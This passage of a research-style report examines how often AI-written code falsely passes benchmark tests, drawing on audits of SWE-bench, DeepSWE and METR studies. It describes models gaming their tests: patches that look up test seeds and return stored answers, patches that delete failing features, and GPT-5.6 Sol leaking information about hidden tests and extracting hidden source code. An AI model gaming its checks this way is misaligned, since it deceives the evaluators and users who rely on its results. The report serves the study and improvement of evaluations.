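As in the example, the main reason was that most exercises were either easy or hard for a given model. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B as having an 87% chance of a correct attempt on 58% of tasks and a 13% chance on the other 42%. With their false-pass rate of 25% and no false rejections, about 84% of passes are correct with one attempt allowed, and about 72% with unlimited attempts.

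For Code Llama and some other models, the share of wrong passes rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why. The experiments covered only coding, with human-written tests, and the models are now old. The basic limit applies to any model, but its level varies because a stronger model gets more hard tasks right.

Resampling with an imperfect checker can also be much better than not checking. In the two-group example, a single unchecked attempt is right on 26% of tasks, half as many as with unlimited attempts and the checker. *VerifiAgent* (2025) reports a related argument by Setlur and colleagues that methods with a checker use extra computation more robustly than methods without one.

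### A checker that can be made stricter

So far, the checker has had a fixed false-pass rate. But many judges return a score, and a developer can make them stricter by raising the passing score. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how this affects resampling in *ROC-n-reroll*.

They use the *ROC curve*, which plots the chance that correct work passes against the chance that wrong work passes, for every possible threshold. At the strict end, near the origin, almost nothing passes. A developer who allows more attempts can use a stricter threshold, and the share of accepted answers that are right then approaches

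*Lc* / (*Lc* + 1 − *c*),

where *L* is the slope of the curve at the origin and *c* is the model's chance of a correct attempt on that question. This is the earlier formula with *L* in place of *a*/*f*, so *L* is the likelihood ratio of the very highest scores. If some threshold accepts at least a little correct work and no wrong work at all, the limit is 100%.

Suppose a task is hard enough that each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct. The original checker passes correct answers 9.5 times as often as wrong ones, so 16% of passes are correct, and getting a pass takes 8.5 attempts on average. A stricter threshold might pass only 10% of correct answers but just 0.01% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1,000. About 95% of passes would then be correct, but getting a pass would take about 477 attempts on average.

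Dorner and colleagues prove a result that partly counters the pessimism about resampling. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, a stricter threshold never makes accepted answers to a given question less accurate. Neither does drawing more attempts and keeping the one with the highest score. This is consistent with the falling accuracy in the two-group example, which has a fixed threshold and several tasks. If the curve isn't concave, for instance because a judge gives its highest scores to a particular kind of wrong answer, a stricter threshold can make accepted answers less accurate.

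A test suite that returns only pass or fail has no threshold to raise, so improving its likelihood ratio takes better tests. Discarding some passes at random wouldn't change the ratio.

A developer can't predict the benefit of a thousand attempts from the benefit of three. Performance with few attempts depends on the lenient end of the curve, performance with many depends on the strict end, and the shape of one end barely constrains the shape of the other. Even if the curve is concave, accuracy might stay the same or rise to 100% as attempts increase.

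Dorner and colleagues checked this with Qwen3 and Llama models on mathematics problems. For individual questions, they drew 1,000 answers each, estimated the judge's curve and closely predicted the accuracy of resampling. On one question, several judges gave almost identical results up to three attempts and then diverged. Across all of GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, a small and a large Qwen3 judge also performed equally well at first and diverged later. The theory covers only one question at a time, so the evidence for whole benchmarks is experimental.

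Resampling also works only if the model sometimes produces a correct answer. If *c* is zero, every answer that passes is wrong, however strict the checker is. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the analysis by combining the ROC curve with a measure of how well the model's attempts cover the correct answers.

The strict end of the curve takes the most data to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold accepts at most 0.01% of wrong answers requires testing about 30,000 answers known to be wrong and accepting none of them, by the 3/*N* rule for *N* trials without a failure.

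## How often do wrong programs pass their tests?

Researchers have rechecked thousands of programs that passed their tests, most of them written by AI models. The reported error rates range from under 1% to over 60%, partly because the studies use different denominators. Some report the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong program. Others report the share of passing programs that are wrong, sometimes counting only those for tasks already known to have weak tests.

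### Program repair and programming contests

The problem became prominent in automated program repair, where a tool edits a faulty program until it passes its test suite. The developers of GenProg, one such tool, reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked its patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Some of the original test scripts had checked only that the program exited without an error. With scripts that checked the output properly, every patch for 37 of the 55 bugs failed. GenProg had correct patches for only 2 of the 105 bugs. Most of the patches amounted to deleting the feature that misbehaved.

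Martinez and colleagues found something similar for Java programs. They inspected 84 patches that had passed the tests and judged only 11 correct, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025).

In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues gave program repair tools one test suite and kept a second hidden. Patches that passed the first suite often failed tests in the second, a problem the researchers called overfitting. A repair tool is in effect resampling, because it tries many edits and keeps one that passes.

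A model that makes many attempts at a contest problem can overfit in the same way. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, which describes DeepMind's system for programming contests. They examined one passing solution to each of 50 problems from each of several collections. The passing solution was wrong for 60% of the problems from APPS and 30% of those from HumanEval, both existing collections. On their own collection, 62% were wrong when each problem had about 12 tests. They then added tests by slightly changing existing inputs and keeping those for which known correct solutions gave the same output. With about 200 tests per problem, only 4% (2 of 50) were wrong. The original shares were so high partly because the model had made up to a million attempts at each problem.

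*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that creates new test inputs by changing existing ones according to their type, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. About 14% of the GPT-4 solutions that passed the original tests were therefore wrong (12.2 of 88.4 percentage points).

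### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from SWE-bench, a larger set of 2,294. Both benchmarks grade a patch with the developers' tests, which fall into two groups:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. They check whether a patch resolves the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix. They check whether a patch breaks something that used to work.

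The agent doesn't see these tests. The grader reads their results from the log, and the patch passes if every test in both groups passes.

The grader runs only the test files that the developers changed when they merged their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a feature tested in another file.

OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen the tasks for SWE-bench Verified. They looked for vague issue descriptions and for tests so specific that they might reject a correct patch. This screening should reduce false rejections, but it does little to prevent false passes.

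### Comparing accepted patches with the developers' fix

Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' existing test files, not just the ones the benchmark uses, on the 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three agents. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test of the program's behaviour that the reference fix passes.

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find errors that the developers' tests miss. It looks for inputs on which an accepted patch and the reference fix behave differently. PatchDiff traces how the developers' tests reach the changed code, then gives a language model both patches and the functions involved, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to exclude tests that fail at random. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 accepted patches, or 29.6%.

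A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because neither the issue nor the project made clear which behaviour people wanted. In one case, the issue asked only that saving a figure should not crash. After the figure was reloaded, its drawing canvas was still accessible with the reference fix but not with the agent's patch.

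If the sample is representative, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff finding a difference. Together they make up about 11% of the accepted patches and inflate the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would put the share of accepted patches at about 31%.

Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else. For example, a geometry library wrongly rejected real coordinates as imaginary when a certain setting was off. One agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so the library then accepted imaginary coordinates too.

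### Adding tests to the benchmark

Comparing each patch by hand is slow, so other researchers have tried to improve the tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. When the reference fix and an agent's patch gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were too weak.

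One task asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The original test left out values in both the *x* and *y* columns. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately, which worked on that test but caused an error when only *x* had missing values.

Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 23 tasks from Lite and 26 from Verified. The new tests showed that 170 of the 599 accepted agent patches for the Lite tasks (28.4%) were wrong, as were 92 of the 584 for the Verified tasks (15.7%). These percentages don't apply to all accepted patches, because they leave out the tasks on which the researchers found no weakness.

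They also found that the grader's log reader sometimes treated a line of description as a test name, so it could miss a failure. Correcting this reversed the acceptance of 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified, including some that the new tests also rejected.

The failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran the UTBoost tests on all 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. Only 105 failed, or about 1%. This was a different and later set of patches, but most of the drop from 15.7% to 1% probably comes from including all the other tasks.

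Their own tool, SWE-ABS, looks for two kinds of weakness in tests. A *coverage gap* is code affected by the fix that the tests never run. A *semantic blind spot* is wrong behaviour that the tests don't detect even though they run the code. To fill coverage gaps, the tool works out which lines depend on the fix and has a language model write tests that run them. To address blind spots, a model writes plausible but wrong versions of the reference fix, as PROBE does, and then writes tests that reject them.

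The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 accepted patches, or 19.8%. On 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one accepted patch failed. The model's first batch of tests exposed wrong patches on 190 of these tasks. Looking for coverage gaps then added 8 tasks, and looking for blind spots added another 53. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

New tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that the new tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the reference fix, and corrected them. Excluding those tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

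Even some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference fix first converts the password to text, but 25 accepted patches don't, so they fail if someone has entered the password as a number. The original test used only a text password. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords.

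### Writing tests for each patch

SWE-ABS writes its tests without looking at the patches they will grade. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, argue that this misses errors specific to one agent's approach. Their tool, TestJack, writes tests for each accepted submission separately:

1. One agent, using GPT-5.5, breaks the task description into requirements and looks for any that the submission might violate.
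2. It writes a test for each suspected violation. The reference solution must pass the test and the submission must fail it.
3. A second agent checks the test against the task description, without using the reference solution to decide what the task requires.

TestJack counts the submission as refuted if at least one test survives. The reference solution guards against tests that no program could pass, and the second agent should exclude tests that require an unrequested detail.

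One of the refuted submissions was for a music server that needed to record where each album's image files were stored. The task explicitly required a new database column for the paths, but the submission didn't create it. The benchmark graded the submission on only one test, which checked that the program found the image files on disk. The project's own database tests would have caught the error, but the benchmark didn't run them.

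When a task implies a requirement without stating it, TestJack counts a violation only if at most half of the models with accepted submissions for that task ignore the requirement. If more than half ignore it, Yao and colleagues blame the task description instead. This rule is practical, but it may excuse some real errors because models can share a misreading.

Yao and colleagues applied TestJack to 4,487 accepted submissions on five benchmarks. The submissions came from recent models, including versions of Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. TestJack refuted 1,545 of the submissions, or 34.4%.

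Almost two-thirds of the accepted submissions came from one benchmark, DeepSWE, which has 113 original programming tasks with hand-written tests. Without DeepSWE, the overall figure would be 18.6%. The 4,487 submissions are also far from independent, because DeepSWE had about 25 accepted submissions per task and one gap in a task's tests could affect many of them.

The last column of the table estimates the false-pass rate from the reported counts, treating a submission as wrong if the benchmark rejected it or TestJack refuted it.

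| Benchmark | All submissions | Accepted | Share of accepted submissions refuted | Estimated false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of accepted submissions that TestJack refuted varies by a factor of seven, but the estimated false-pass rate hardly varies. The main reason is that, by this count, about 74% of all submissions on DeepSWE were wrong, compared with 26% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE's higher share of refuted submissions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its tests are weaker.

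This estimate assumes that the benchmarks rejected no correct work and that TestJack made no mistakes. Neither is quite true, so the close agreement between the benchmarks may be partly luck.

### Can a wrong patch pass, and did one?

These studies all recheck patches that agents submitted as solutions. Another way to assess a test suite is to ask a model for a patch that passes the tests without solving the task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests, the beginning of the reference fix and an instruction not to submit that fix.

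Rajan first discarded passing patches that were the same as the reference fix apart from trivial details. For the rest, another model wrote a script that ran the patch and the reference on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as "hackable" if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference.

| Model asked for a wrong patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable, with a difference on an input the issue describes |
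|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, mean of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix, mean of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same each time, so the rate depends on the model attacking them as well as on the tests. It also depends on how many times the model tries. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, but on 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) at least once. The 49 tasks in Rajan's sample were the first in the dataset and came from two projects, so none of these rates is a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark.

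The comparison with the reference was necessary because 28 of the 91 passing patches that Sonnet 5.5 wrote without access to the reference fix matched it. Fixing a small bug may be the easiest way to pass the tests, although the model could also have reproduced the fix from its training data.

A task can be hackable without having inflated any real scores. To see whether weak tests raise real scores, Rajan looked at 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. The submissions succeeded 28.6 percentage points more often on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But the hackable tasks made up nearly all the tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 could get any patch to pass, correct or not. When Rajan accounted for this by comparing the hackable tasks with random sets of tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, the result of a single run was no longer statistically significant. Combining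 three runs gave better evidence that weak tests raise scores (p = 0.014), though Rajan calls the effect modest.

Rajan then checked 1,344 accepted patches that five leading models on DeepSWE's public leaderboard had actually submitted. After the full review, only 12 (0.9%) counted as wrong. A separate attempt to hack DeepSWE had succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, while the same attack worked on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro.

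### Why the estimates differ so much

TestJack refuted 43.5% of accepted submissions on DeepSWE, and Rajan confirmed errors in 0.9%. The two audits used different models, submissions and versions of the benchmark. Rajan also left out tasks that someone had already fixed or excluded, which may have removed some of the weakest tests. But the steps in Rajan's review suggest a more important reason:

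| Step | Patches left | Share of the 1,344 |
|---|---|---|
| Result differs from the reference on a stated requirement | 542 | 40.3% |
| Two models independently judge the patch wrong | 47 | 3.5% |
| A stricter model review confirms the error | 12 | 0.9% |

The first figure is close to TestJack's 43.5%. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the audits' results vary less in how often accepted patches differ from the reference than in how often those differences are errors. In the final review, 20 of the 47 patches had harmless differences and 15 remained uncertain.

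Requiring several reviewers to agree reduces the number of correct patches labelled wrong, but it also misses more patches that really are wrong. If each of three reviewers independently recognised 60% of wrong patches, all three would agree on only about 22% of them. Rajan therefore describes the 12 patches as a lower bound. The new tests written for those 12 patches also rejected 19 other accepted but unreviewed patches for the same tasks.

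TestJack has the opposite problem, because one bad test is enough to mark a correct submission wrong. Suppose it wrote ten tests for each submission, and each test had an independent 3% chance of requiring something the task didn't and getting past the second agent. About 26% of correct submissions would then fail at least one test. Running the tests on the reference solution wouldn't prevent this, since the reference may have the unnecessary feature too.

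Yao and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they ran three methods on the same 2,931 accepted submissions from DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon:

| Method | Accepted submissions rejected |
|---|---|
| SWE-ABS, with tests written in advance | 248 (8.5%) |
| Full TestJack audit of each submission | 1,265 (43.2%) |
| Cheaper TestJack, which reuses tests across submissions | 1,863 (63.6%) |

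The cheaper version of TestJack audits a few submissions for each task and runs any test it finds on all the others. The full audit refuted only about half of the submissions this version rejected, and only about half of those SWE-ABS rejected. Yao and colleagues mostly blame vague task descriptions for the disagreement between the two versions. In one DeepSWE task, a new setting had two sensible meanings when automatic scrolling was off. The reference solution used one, all 30 submissions used the other, and the description didn't specify which was right.

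The 34.4% shows that many accepted submissions fail tests that the reference passes and that a language model classified as fair, but it is not a settled share of wrong programs. The 0.9% shows only how many errors survive an unusually demanding review. Both audits relied on models for these final judgements. Some of the errors are clear by either standard, such as the missing database column and the 68 patches that failed the developers' own tests.

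The table lists the main results with their denominators. "Passing" means accepted by the original tests.

| Study | Rechecked | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2015 | GenProg's reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs | Properly run tests and inspection | Correct fixes for 2 of 105 bugs |
| AlphaCode, 2022 | One passing solution to each of 50 problems per collection | Inspection | 30% to 62% wrong with the original tests, 4% after adding tests to CodeContests |
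| EvalPlus, 2023 | GPT-4's solutions on HumanEval | About 80 times as many tests | Score down from 88.4% to 76.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, PatchDiff, 2025 | 877 passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | All developers' tests, then generated tests and inspection of a sample | 7.8% failed developers' tests; about 11% wrong in total |
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost, 2025 | 599 and 584 passing patches, only on tasks with weak tests, SWE-bench Lite and Verified | Generated tests, with human review | 28.4% and 15.7% wrong |
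| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS, 2026 | 11,041 passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | Generated tests, corrected after inspection | 19.8% rejected |
| Yao and colleagues, TestJack, 2026 | 4,487 passing submissions, five benchmarks | Tests written for each submission | 34.4% refuted |
| Rajan, attack, 2026 | 49 tasks, SWE-bench Verified | Behaviour of the reference fix | 22.4% or 57.8% of tasks accepted a differing patch, depending on the model |
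| Rajan, leaderboard, 2026 | 1,344 passing patches, DeepSWE | Behaviour of the reference fix and three model reviews | 0.9% judged wrong |

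## By what standard is a pass called false?

Whether a pass counts as false depends on what a reviewer compares it with. Rajan measured one set of patches against three standards. The patches came from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks made by planting bugs in working code. SWE-smith includes 5,016 records of an AI agent's attempts at these tasks, which were used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Only attempts that passed the task's tests were included.

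The reference fix for each task is the original code without the planted bug. Rajan set aside patches that matched it, took one of the remaining patches per task from 12 projects, and compared the behaviour of 873 of them with the reference:

| Standard for calling a pass false | Patches | Share of the 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
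| A model reviewer judges the fix wrong | 60 | 6.9% |

About 7% of the patches Rajan extracted matched the reference, so all three shares would be slightly lower among passing patches in general.

For the last row, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 patches that differed on an input from the issue. It judged 60 wrong and 91 harmless, and left 18 undecided. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the same patches without seeing those verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 and also judged 32 others wrong. The share of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if one verdict is enough. No person labelled any patches, and models from a single family wrote the test inputs and did all the reviewing, so they may miss the same errors.

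Some of the 60 are wrong by any reasonable standard. One patch detected the random seeds that the test used and returned answers from a stored table. Another removed a login service's check for an encrypted connection.

The 6.9% may also be too low, because the reviews didn't cover the 361 patches that differed only on inputs the issue doesn't mention. Some of these may have broken features that used to work, as half of the wrong patches examined by Wang and colleagues did.

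### Why a difference from the reference is not yet an error

For an input *x*, let *S*(*x*) be the set of results that people would accept. A patch *p* is wrong if *p*(*x*) is outside *S*(*x*) for some *x*. Comparing *p* with the reference *r* instead checks whether *p*(*x*) equals *r*(*x*). The two checks agree for every patch only if *r*(*x*) is the single acceptable result for every input.

Often several results are acceptable. If the order of names within a department doesn't matter, a staff list sorted by department can put Adams before Cole or Cole before Adams, so two programs can produce different lists and both be right. Many of the differences that Opus judged harmless were of this kind, such as differences in order, formatting or random draws.

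The reference can also be wrong. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. A language model had written these issues, and its descriptions didn't always match the original code.

Harmless differences are more common in some kinds of task than in others. Rajan repeated the analysis on R2E-Gym, another set of training data, whose references are developers' real changes to their projects. There are usually more valid ways to add a feature than to undo a small planted bug. In R2E-Gym, 59% of 485 patches differed only on inputs outside the issue, compared with 41% in SWE-smith. The share judged wrong was similar, at 5.4%.

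### Would a maintainer merge it?

A software project's maintainers decide whether to add a patch to the project's code (merge it). In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest.

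The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They could accept it or request changes.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being ready, so much of the disagreement seems to concern the finishing touches.

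To adjust for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted merge rate would be 50%. Adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

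This adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a false-pass rate of zero. It assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, a merge rate of 34% would mean that (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%, of the patches were good, rather than the 50% the adjustment gives. Maintainers may also have recognised some human patches as ones their project had merged, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted AI scores too low. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval is about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty.

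The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches contained bugs or didn't resolve the issue, and some broke other code. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A verbose patch that fixes the bug is a correct pass for someone who only needs the fix, but a false pass for a maintainer who wants code that others can read and change later. METR's result therefore doesn't mean that half of the passing patches fail to work.

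The choice of standard also affects how much progress the models seem to have made. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests much less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the only problem with many of its additional passes was poor code quality. It was therefore a large improvement at writing working code, but maintainers accepted barely more of its patches.

METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after a review. It expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The study covers one benchmark and one set-up for running the agents, and newer models may do better. METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but considers this weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best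 at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

### Stopping a crash and fixing a bug

Many benchmarks for security bugs use a much simpler standard, which is that an input known to crash the program no longer crashes it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compared this with a stricter standard on 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. The stricter standard also included each project's existing tests and the tests its maintainers had added with their own fix.

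| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes the maintainers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that fail the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in nearly every benchmark task, but about a third of the patches that did so failed the maintainers' new tests. The existing tests hardly helped to identify the failing patches, since almost every patch passed them.

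One of the bugs was in *range*, a function in the programming language PHP that lists the values between two endpoints. The call range(9.9, []) crashed because PHP wrongly treated both endpoints as text. The maintainers corrected the check that decides whether the endpoints are text. A more defensive patch could raise an error whenever either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests. But PHP is designed to allow calls such as range(9.9, '0'), where it converts the text to a number. The defensive patch rejects these calls, and the maintainers' new test includes this one.

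The defensive patch is wrong because it breaks a feature that PHP users rely on. The overall 32.7% is harder to interpret. Le and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers' tests can be incomplete or too narrow, so failing one doesn't prove that the vulnerability is still there. They also left out bugs whose fix came without a useful new test, so their sample probably overrepresents well-maintained projects.

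A good test can still produce the wrong result if the grading script mishandles it. In one case, an agent correctly fixed a bug in the web framework Fiber and also updated an existing test. The maintainers had changed the same test, so the script couldn't insert their version and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. Le and colleagues now restore the test files to their original state before adding the maintainers' tests.

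*PatchBench* (2026) reports a similarly high score on SEC-bench, a set of 300 security tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of them under the original rules, which check one crashing input and run the benchmark's own validation commands. Some of these patches may only suppress the crash or break normal use, and the model may have memorised others.

Code can also do everything its users asked for and still be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 79.3% of the agent solutions that passed functional tests had security vulnerabilities.

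### When a model cheats

Sometimes people care how a model reached a result as well as whether the result is right. This became a problem in June 2026, when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these runs:

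| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If the question is how often the model completes tasks within the rules, cheating should count as failure. But the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours may underestimate what it can do. Counting cheating runs as successes may overestimate it, because the model gets credit for tasks it may not be able to solve. Excluding them is only fair if the tasks on which the model cheated were otherwise like the rest. Excluding them also left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon.

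METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software skills were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats.

### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks mostly found the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. The first, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covers the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't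 mention. The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

One task was to make a diagram tool use Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function, *get_annotation*, which their tests import by name, but the task description never mentions that name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check what the patch does.

Another task came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model can fix the described issue correctly and still fail.

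The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Because the audit covered tasks that o3 often failed, it probably included a disproportionate number of tests that reject correct work and too few that accept almost anything, since o3 would usually have passed those. We therefore can't tell from this audit which error is more common on SWE-bench Verified.

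METR's maintainers found far fewer false rejections. They reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the tests, which covered 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. The 95% interval for that share of tasks is wide, about 1% to 18%. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that *could* reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers looked for correct patches that the tests *had* rejected. A task with an unfair test would therefore count in OpenAI's review but not in METR's if all its failed patches were bad.

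Unfair tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called *edit_only* that the description didn't explicitly request. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. Someone who followed the description but didn't know Django's later history would probably have failed.

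OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 it published a similar audit of that benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and the flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks being judged broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the unflagged tasks, so any broken ones that the filter missed would raise both percentages. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

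The two reviews identified the same types of flaw in 74% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how often they agreed on whether a task was broken. The engineers could choose several types for one task and did so more often than the agents.

Most of the flaws make tests reject correct work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two. But the engineers named tests that check too little as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. By the engineers' count, then, more than a quarter of the broken tasks had tests that were mainly too lenient.

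Other audits of SWE-Bench Pro also found many tests that were too strict. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguous issues or narrow tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a project that corrected 102 tasks with publicly reported problems, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes the benchmark's repair, also lists both errors among the defects.

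OpenAI says the tests are strict because developers write them to check one specific change, whose function names and output format they already know. The developers have no reason to allow for solutions that nobody has proposed.

### What a stricter checker costs

A program must pass every test in a suite, so adding a test can never make the suite accept more programs. It therefore can't increase the number of false passes or reduce the number of false rejections.

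Suppose a suite accepts *R* right programs and *W* wrong ones. A new test rejects a share *d* of the wrong programs and a share *e* of the right ones. It removes *dW* false passes and adds *eR* false rejections, so the total number of errors falls only if

*d*/*e* > *R*/*W*.

For example, a test that rejects 30% of the wrong programs and 5% of the right ones has a ratio of 6.

| Accepted before | False passes removed | False rejections added | Share of passes that are right |
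|---|---|---|---|
| 500 right, 500 wrong | 150 | 25 | rises from 50% to 58% |
| 900 right, 100 wrong | 30 | 45 | rises from 90% to 92% |

In the second case the test causes more errors than it removes, even though the passes become more reliable. Inspecting only the passes would show an improvement but miss the 45 correct programs that the suite now rejects. The same test can be useful for a weak model and harmful for a strong one, because the strong model submits more correct programs.

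The test of range(9.9, '0') checks behavior that PHP promises its users, so any correct fix should pass it. But tests written without much care can reject a lot of correct work. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote to block wrong patches also failed on the reference fix. Running each test on the reference catches these mistakes, but it doesn't catch an unnecessary requirement that the reference meets, such as the name *get_annotation*.

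### Choosing a standard

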